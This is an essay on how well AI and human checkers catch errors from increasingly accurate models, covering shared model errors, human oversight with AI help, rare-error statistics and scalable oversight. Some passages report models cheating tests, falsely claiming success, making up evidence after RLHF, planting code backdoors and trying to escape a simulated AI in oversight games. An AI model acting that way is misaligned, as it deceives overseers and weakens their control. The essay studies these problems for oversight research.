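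They also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker checker. For answers from strong models, the two improved accuracy by similar amounts, never more than about 10 points. This is partly because throwing out bad answers can't improve a model's accuracy by more than its error rate, so even a perfect checker adds only 5 points to a model that is 95% accurate. But that limit doesn't explain why the gap between the two checkers' catch rates also narrowed.

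Harder problems raised the false-alarm rate but did not consistently lower the catch rate. The checkers' written reasoning suggests that false alarms rose because a checker often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so it rejects a correct answer when its own solution is wrong. On the hard problems, 39% of the false alarms contained a mistake of this kind.

### Models that make the same mistakes

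A checker that works by solving the problem again misses an error only if it makes the same one. Let $b$ be the checker's accuracy on the questions that the first model got wrong, and let $g$ be the chance that the two wrong answers coincide when both are wrong. Then

$$\text{miss rate} = (1-b)\,g.$$

Suppose the checker gets 40% of those questions right. If there are three wrong options and the models choose among them independently and at random, $g$ is 1/3 and the miss rate is 20%. If $g$ is 0.6, the miss rate is 36%.

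Real models are closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

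Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to the first leaderboard. It predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will agree about 74% of the time when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

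Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. A grader of this kind therefore raises many false alarms when it checks a stronger model, and it still misses the errors the two share.

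Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a different way. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about their mistakes. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, two models whose errors are unrelated should agree with probability

$$c = a_1a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}.$$

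Similarity is then the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most that it could be:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - c}{1-c}.$$

Take questions with four options. Two models that are each 60% accurate should agree 41% of the time by chance, and two that are 90% accurate should agree 81% of the time. If the first pair actually agrees on 62% of questions and the second on 88%, both have a similarity of about 0.35, despite the large difference in raw agreement. (The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to every option instead of just their final choices.)

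Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, one of broad knowledge and one of reasoning. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so greater agreement on those questions probably doesn't explain the trend.

They also had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key. Every grader gave higher scores to models similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this reflects real differences in accuracy, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 with accuracy held constant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the two models were actually right 41%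 and 51% of the time, respectively.

A faulty answer key can make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. For six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right.

Faults like these distort the results for accurate models most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and two models know the true answers to them. If each model has 400 answers marked wrong, these 20 are 5% of its apparent errors. If each has 80 marked wrong, they are 25%. Agreement on "errors" would then rise with accuracy even if the models never shared a real mistake. Faulty keys probably explain some of the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found, but can't easily explain why graders favour similar models once accuracy is held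 constant.

Asking more models helps less if they share their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, and the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting a stronger one could explain part of the majority vote's shortfall, so shared errors may not account for all of it. Still, a reviewer who took agreement among the models as a sign of correctness would have missed many errors.

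### Checkers from a different family

Shared errors are a reason to choose a checker that differs from the model it checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's benefit as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. For example, if a model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right, a checker that accepts 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones accepts 740 answers. Of these, 540 (73%) are right, a gain of 13 percentage points.

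Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked other models in its family, and generally largest across families. The researchers also compared the wording and content of models' solutions using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. In 108 pairings of models from different families, gains also tended to be smaller when the solutions were more similar. The results from the cross-model probe, which uses a second model's activations, are consistent with this pattern.

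Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared two Qwen families before and after training for reasoning. After training, the models gained less from checking their own answers and were more useful for checking answers from other families.

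One possible reason is that reasoning models already check themselves while they work, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

These results are compatible with Zhou and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues kept the checker fixed and made the answerer stronger, which lowered the catch rate. Lu and colleagues also made the checker stronger, which helped if it came from another family. Someone who upgrades their model can therefore recover some of the lost catch rate by also upgrading to a strong checker from another family, though neither experiment shows whether this recovers all of it. Accurate models from different developers are becoming more similar, which suggests that the advantage of an outside checker may shrink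 over time.

Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking an obscure fact takes about the same knowledge as supplying it.

### What happened to human judgement after RLHF

People might not have the blind spots that models share, but RLHF may train a model to produce wrong answers that people approve of, as well as right ones.

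Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two models with about 7 billion parameters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and the students could write and run their own tests.

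RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but it barely changed how many were correct. Wen and colleagues tested whether the errors themselves had become more convincing by looking only at questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On the story questions, the share of these errors that people caught fell from 59% to 35% with one reward model and from 53% to 30% with another. On the programs, it fell by 18 points.

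The judges described how this happened in their comments. Some of the trained model's arguments for wrong answers quoted selectively from the story or made up evidence. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Some faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote.

However, the training was unusual. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories at all, so they could favour arguments only for sounding right. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

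Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the story settings with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model had learned to exploit the reward. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges. The fall in catch rates was real for the original models, and it shows that errors can become harder to catch without any gain in accuracy. But it is weak evidence about what RLHF does when the training gives the model a fair chance to be correct.

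### People with and without AI help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger experiment on whether an AI assistant helps people correct AI errors. Sampura Research led the project, and the team included researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by a model, and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

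They tested two kinds of help:

- A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. People saw them in random order, without the model's confidence.
- A version of Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. People could edit these and answer the rest.

People answered correctly 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its suggestions. On the questions that Gemini got wrong alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's suggestions.

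Converting the Sonnet results to 1,000 questions shows how the average stayed nearly the same:

| | Questions | People right, alone | People right, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With the suggestions, people correctly answered about 48 more of the questions the model got right and 56 fewer of those it got wrong. The 48 don't help someone who already has the model's answers, while the 56 are lost corrections that only the people could have supplied.

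The table shows how often people working alone answered correctly when the model was wrong. They never saw the model's answer, so these figures aren't quite catch rates. Someone who gave a different wrong answer would also have disagreed with the model, which could have led a reviewer to look again. People therefore disagreed with the model's wrong answers at least as often as these figures show.

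People appear to have relied heavily on what the assistant gave them. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its other suggestions was right, only 11% of people who picked a suggestion chose the right one on a test of deception, and 16% did on a test about emotional conversations. On questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers and seldom supplied their own. On unsafe plans for AI agents, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini.

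Shi and colleagues do not treat these differences between groups as proof that the help caused them. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the study cannot show whether the method or the model mattered more. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting people. Even so, both kinds of help came with a large drop on questions the model got wrong.

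Help greatly raised accuracy on some tasks, including a gain of more than 30 points on a test about bias. The form of the help may matter too. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

Unaided people's errors overlapped less with a model's than the two models' errors did with each other (a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60). Choosing the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided people had it would raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but in practice nobody knows which to trust. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing, mostly based on confidence. Even with the rule that happened to do best on the test questions in each setting, the combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources.

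*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a smaller human contribution. The AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and people correctly answered another 8.9%, or about 29% of the ones it got wrong. On questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions rather than overruling wrong ones.

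People's advantage may also depend on knowing things that the model doesn't. *Confirmation bias* re-examines earlier results that seemed to favour simple methods of scalable oversight, and concludes that the human judges' extra knowledge probably contributed to those results. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. In a preprint of the same work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also report two experiments in which people knew that the model was usually but not always right. The methods they tested did not help overall, but in one experiment people caught more of the model's errors when they saw arguments for both possible answers.

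### Which flaws readers notice

Even a weak model gives some wrong answers in which nothing looks wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) examined the small language model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. Of 3,019 short answers to which the model had given a confidence of at least 80%, 2,161 were wrong.

The researchers then trained a classifier to separate right from wrong answers using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.55 for Apple's model, barely better than guessing, and between 0.54 and 0.64 for three other small models. The figure for Gemma was slightly lower than Apple's, although Pandey and colleagues call Apple's errors the hardest to detect. Asking Apple's model the same question five times worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia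 and 0.79 on school mathematics.

No people took part in this test, and the features leave out what the answer says, so a user who knows the subject could do better. The result limits how widely Zhou and colleagues' explanation applies, because here a weak model made errors with almost no visible signs. A long mathematical solution has room for contradictions and slips, but a short factual answer may be just a wrong name.

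In longer explanations, some flaws are much easier to see than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, took sound explanations in which a model reasoned step by step about a moral question with a picture, and planted one kind of flaw in some of them. Each of 800 people then saw one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Explanation | Share of people who reported an error |
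|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

The first row is the false-alarm rate. People reported an error in explanations with a missing step only 24 percentage points more often than in sound ones, compared with more than 50 points for the other two flaws. AI models doing the same task were also much worse at noticing omissions. Confident wording cut the odds that someone would report an error by about 40%. People who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report one.

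Park and colleagues then found that omissions were the most common flaw in real explanations from six models. The planted flaws concern moral reasoning, where people may disagree about what an explanation needs to include, so the exact rates may not apply to mathematics or code. But an overlooked case in a proof is also an omission, and Zhou and colleagues found such errors in strong models' work.

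As with self-consistent errors, a change in the mix of flaws could by itself lower the catch rate. Suppose half of an old model's flawed explanations contain a contradiction and half have a missing step. At the rates in the table, people would catch 54% of them. If one-fifth of a newer model's flawed explanations contained a contradiction and four-fifths had a missing step, people would catch 45%.

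## Oversight when errors are rare

A checker can keep the same catch rate and false-alarm rate and still become harder to use as the model improves. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. This is how it does on 10,000 answers at three error rates:

| Error rate | Errors | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Yield | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
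| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% | 125 |

If $e$ is the error rate, $d$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{false alarms per error caught} = \frac{f(1-e)}{d\,e}.$$

When errors are rare, $1-e$ is close to 1, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the false alarms per error caught. To get back to a yield of 50% at an error rate of 0.1%, the checker would have to lower its false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.08% without missing a larger share of errors.

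The flags are still informative. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by $d/f$, which is 8 here, whatever the error rate. In the bottom row, someone who checks all 1,007 flagged answers finds 8 errors, while 1,007 answers picked at random would contain about one. But people can no longer act on a flag without checking the answer first. Discarding every flagged answer removes two wrong answers for each right one at an error rate of 20%, but 125 right answers for each wrong one at 0.1%.

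Adding checkers helps if their mistakes are independent. With three independent checkers, each as good as the first, an answer that all three flag has a 34% chance of being wrong even when the error rate is 0.1%. But all three flag only about half of the errors (0.8³ = 51%), and AI checkers' mistakes tend to overlap.

### Random audits

A company can also open answers at random. The chance of seeing at least one error among $n$ of them is $1-(1-e)^n$, so a 95% chance requires

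$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{3}{e}.$$

That is 14 answers at an error rate of 20%, 299 at 1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. By the same formula, if an audit of 300 random answers finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, but it could still be 0.5%, which is 50 times 0.01%.

These figures assume that the auditor notices every error. If auditors notice only 80%, the last figure rises to about 37,400.

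Auditing flagged answers is quicker than auditing random ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, an auditor needs to read 2,995 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing an error, but only 376 flagged ones. However, auditing flagged answers can't reveal the errors that the checker missed, which are among the unflagged answers. The error rate there is about 0.02%, so an auditor would need to read about 13,500 unflagged answers for a 95% chance of seeing an error.

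### Testing the checker

When errors are rare, it is hard to measure a checker's catch rate, the share of errors it catches. Estimating a catch rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 errors, which someone has to find without the checker's help. That means fully checking about 300 random answers if the error rate is 20%, but about 60,000 if it is 0.1%. At the lower error rate, a test of 3,000 answers would include about three errors, and a checker that caught all three could still have a true catch rate as low as 37%.

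Automatic grading against an answer key saves labour but introduces errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 1% of questions and the model for 0.1%. Out of 10,000 answers, the key then marks about 110 as wrong, though about 100 of them are right. A perfect checker would flag only the 10 real errors, so its catch rate measured against the key would be 9%. A worse checker that had learned the key's mistakes would score higher. If the model's error rate were 20%, the key's mistakes would hardly matter, because real errors would outnumber correct answers marked wrong by about 25 to one.

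AI graders don't solve this problem. In *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), pairs of language models graded the severity of errors in other models' answers on a scale from 0 to 4. A manual audit found that about a third of the scores of 2, which indicate a moderate factual error, were too harsh.

If a company plants 60 known errors in the checker's normal workload, it can estimate the catch rate without having to audit 60,000 answers. Many countries require something similar at airports, where a system projects fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Gemma, for instance, was better at recognising wrong answers that researchers had supplied than its own wrong answers.

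### People looking for rare targets

So far the catch rate has stayed fixed. When the checker is a person, it may fall simply because errors are rare.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors asked people to search images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar rise but questioned its cause. Their 20 participants looked for a tool among other objects, and half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

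| Images with a target | Missed, no corrections | Missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without corrections, rare targets led to three times as many misses, but with corrections the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the target but had got into the habit of answering "absent" too fast. They doubted that this would affect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited an earlier radiology study that had found no significant effect.

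Later evidence from a hospital suggests that experts doing slower work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of patients' scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, though one would expect radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where they think patients are waiting for a result.

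Most experiments since then have found an effect in the same direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. So they missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some weak results were never published. More than half of the eligible comparisons had to be left out because they lacked the necessary data.

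Some studies found no effect of rarity. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

A person checking a tedious queue may become more reluctant to flag errors. Under signal detection theory, someone with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% might then shift to 60% and 3%. If 0.1% of outputs are wrong, false alarms per catch would fall from 125 to about 50, but twice as many errors would get through.

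Errors can still be rare in a reviewer's queue when an automatic checker flags answers first. At an error rate of 0.1%, the checker's yield, or the share of flagged answers that were wrong, was 0.8%, about as rare as cancer in the planted-case study. If the reviewer misses 30% of the flagged errors, as the radiologists did in the clinic, the checker and reviewer together catch 56% of all errors. At the laboratory miss rate of 12%, they would catch 70%.

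A type of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who is used to finding wrong dates may overlook the occasional invented source.

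#### Attempts to fix it

Researchers have had trouble reducing these misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that failed, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

Planting known targets worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among L-shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback, whether these were grouped in one block or spread out at about one in every six displays. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it was planted. Planted errors would therefore have to resemble the errors the model makes,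 which is difficult because people know least about the errors they have been missing. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

The right remedy depends on why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. Shorter shifts might reduce these lapses more than extra training would. Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when told after each image whether they were right, probably because the answer was nearly always that there was no target. A reviewer who investigates many flags and finds nothing gets similar feedback.

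All of these studies used images, and in some of them people typically answered within a few seconds. Checking a long proof or a report is different work, so the exact miss rates won't apply there. But there is a second reason to expect people to be less vigilant when they check an accurate model. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer who accepts everything is also right 99.9% of the time and saves a lot of effort.

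*Confirmation bias* gives some evidence that people do defer. In its second experiment, people looked up the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong. The paper also re-examines Bowman and colleagues' experiment with an AI assistant. On general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well mainly by answering what they already knew and accepting the assistant's answer to everything else, a method that catches no errors outside their own knowledge.

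### Errors in automated safety research

Some work has no answer key at all. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on alignment, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend. Each generation of agents would help to assess whether the next is safe to use. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, and it argues that this could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work:

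1. The assessment depends on judgements that people make badly and that have no clear test. One is how much a laboratory test of honesty tells us about a model's behaviour in real use.
2. Agents learn from people's approval of their work, so they also learn the mistakes that people approve of. Review removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others.
3. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, the error could come to light only after people have put a dangerous model to use.

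The second step is the selection effect again, which is sound but doesn't establish the stronger claim that training makes errors more deceptive than those in human research. The evidence for that claim is thin. The best-known experiment on people and RLHF found that people caught a smaller share of the model's errors after training, but the training data made it hard for the model to learn to give correct answers. Human researchers also write to persuade reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in either AI or human research.

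They concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and their own examples fit this. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models often go wrong on hard tasks, but the developers could count these cases only because they could detect them.

The third step is convincing for irreversible disasters but less convincing for smaller failures, which people can observe in limited use and learn from.

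Bowkis and colleagues make a separate, stronger argument about combining evidence. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose ten papers each find that a new model isn't scheming, and each had an 80% chance of this result if the model isn't scheming and a 40% chance if it is. If scheming was initially as likely as not and the papers are independent, together they would lower its probability to 1 in 1,025.

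Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the model is scheming. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.9\times 0.4^{10} + 0.1\times 0.8^{10}} \approx 9.9,$$

so the probability of scheming is about 9%, roughly 90 times higher. More papers of this kind can never bring it below 1 in 11. Nothing is wrong with any single paper except an assumption that it shares with the rest, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time might find no error. AI-written research may be particularly prone to this, because agents can produce many papers from the same model and training data.

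The usual proposals for scalable oversight break a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the parts will still need judgement, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are related. They suggest a test in which one team hides errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The test would be similar to planting weapons in X-ray images, and it could measure whether AI-written errors are harder to catch.

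### Overseers weaker than the system they oversee

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had language models play games in which the overseer tries to stop or expose the other model. They rated both models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model had a general score, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers, and a separate score for each role in each game.

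From these they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system with a general score 400 points higher:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

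Debate appears to have the highest success rate, but a judge who flips a coin would succeed half the time. Guessing almost never works in the other games. The estimated success rates fall further for stronger systems.

The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages helps only in games that favour the overseer. For example, suppose the overseer has an even chance against a system 400 points stronger, and ability raises both sides' scores equally. Two stages of 200 points would each succeed 76% of the time, so both would succeed 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a single stage of 400. But if the overseer has an even chance only against a system of equal strength, a single stage of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, and two stages of 200 both succeed only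 6% of the time.

The low figures come from lines that the researchers fitted to the results, and they may be too pessimistic for code. In the games themselves, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers. In the code task, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer.

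The games also involve models that the researchers had told to deceive. Ordinary errors aren't adapted to get past the checker, so overseers may do better against them than these figures suggest.

### Checking 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has clearer standards than safety research, but OpenAI still had to withdraw or revise some of the 722 manuscripts it released in October 2026. Its accompanying notes warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

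Estimating an error rate from three withdrawals requires knowing what share of the fatally flawed manuscripts readers had caught by then. If they had caught 80%, about four manuscripts were fatally flawed. If they had caught 10%, about 30 were, or 4% of the release. All three withdrawals also trace back to one sign error, so they count as only one independent observation. One mistake in a construction that other papers use can do more damage than several isolated mistakes.

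The manuscripts took much less effort to produce than to check. Chen reports OpenAI's estimate that each result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a specialist can easily spend longer than that reading one difficult proof. OpenAI also can't count on volunteers to do the checking. A group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody had asked for the work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with the company. According to 金融界, the Fields medallist Terence Tao shared their statement.

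Computer-checkable proofs remove much of this burden. If the proof assistant Lean accepts a complete proof, every step follows from the axioms and definitions in the code. (Authors can leave placeholders for missing steps or add their own axioms, but Lean can list both.) Nobody has to search such a proof for a wrong sign, so falling yield is largely no longer a problem for this type of error.

Readers learn much less from a failure to compile. A correct proof will also fail if its author hasn't spelled out enough detail, so readers can't use Lean to decide which of the unformalised manuscripts to doubt. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code, but neither did about 55% of the release, so the withdrawals are weak evidence for Lean's value here.

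People still have to read the statement that Lean has checked. A theorem can be true in Lean because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is prime, since no such numbers exist. A definition can also describe a slightly different object from the one mathematicians have in mind.

The code may also leave out a paper's main theorem, as the Xena blog found for about 38 of the 290 results with code (13%). These gaps aren't errors, but they would mislead a reader who assumed that "comes with Lean code" meant "Lean has checked the main theorem". Checking for them is worth the effort, because they are fairly common and finding one only requires comparing two statements.

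### When fewer errors means less harm

These problems do not make an inaccurate model safer by default. If the checker catches 80% of errors in both cases, lowering the model's error rate from 20% to 0.1% reduces the errors missed in 10,000 answers from 400 to 2. The people who investigate the checker's flags spend more of their time on false alarms, but most users would gladly accept that for 398 fewer undetected errors.

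How much harm the missed errors do also depends on how many answers people use and how bad each error is. If $N$ is the number of answers and $s$ the average harm of a missed error, then

$$\text{total harm} = N\,e\,(1-d)\,s.$$

A large enough fall in the error rate can outweigh large increases in the other terms. Suppose people use the new model ten times as much, the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, so that the share of errors missed triples, and the average missed error does five times as much harm. With the same error rate, these changes would multiply total harm by 10 × 3 × 5 = 150. But the error rate has fallen by a factor of 200, so total harm drops by a quarter. If the error rate had fallen only tenfold, from 20% to 2%, total harm would have risen 15-fold.

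Errors could become more severe as models become more accurate, either because people trust the models with more important work or because the errors themselves are worse. Wang's study of 21 open models shows that error rates alone are not enough to test the second explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but DeepSeek's errors were more often severe. According to the fitted curves, with each extra point on the four-point severity scale, the number of errors falls to 22% of its previous level for DeepSeek and 8% for Ministral.

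It is less clear whether larger models make worse errors. Among models of the standard design, Wang found that larger ones had relatively more errors at the severe end, with a rank correlation of −0.86 between model size and how fast errors become rarer as severity increases. But when Wang included all errors instead of only the most severe ones, the correlation reversed to +0.79. Wang thinks larger models make fewer small errors, so severe errors make up a larger share of the rest. This need not mean they make more severe errors in total. The study has a single author, and the ranking of models changed substantially when he used a coarser scale.

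A larger volume of answers can cancel the benefit of greater accuracy, even if the checker and the severity of errors stay the same, because people have to investigate the flagged answers. Suppose a company has 50 reviewers who can each open 100 flagged answers a day. Its old model gives 10,000 answers a day, 20% of them wrong. The checker flags 2,400, the reviewers open them all, and 400 errors go undetected.

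The new model gives a million answers a day and gets 0.1% of them, or 1,000, wrong. The checker flags 800 of these errors, along with 99,900 right answers. The reviewers can open only 5,000 of the flagged answers, so if they choose at random, they find about 40 errors and miss 960. Although the new model is wrong 200 times less often than the old one, more than twice as many errors get through each day. If reviewers could open every flagged answer, they would miss only 200 errors, but that would take about 1,000 reviewers instead of 50.
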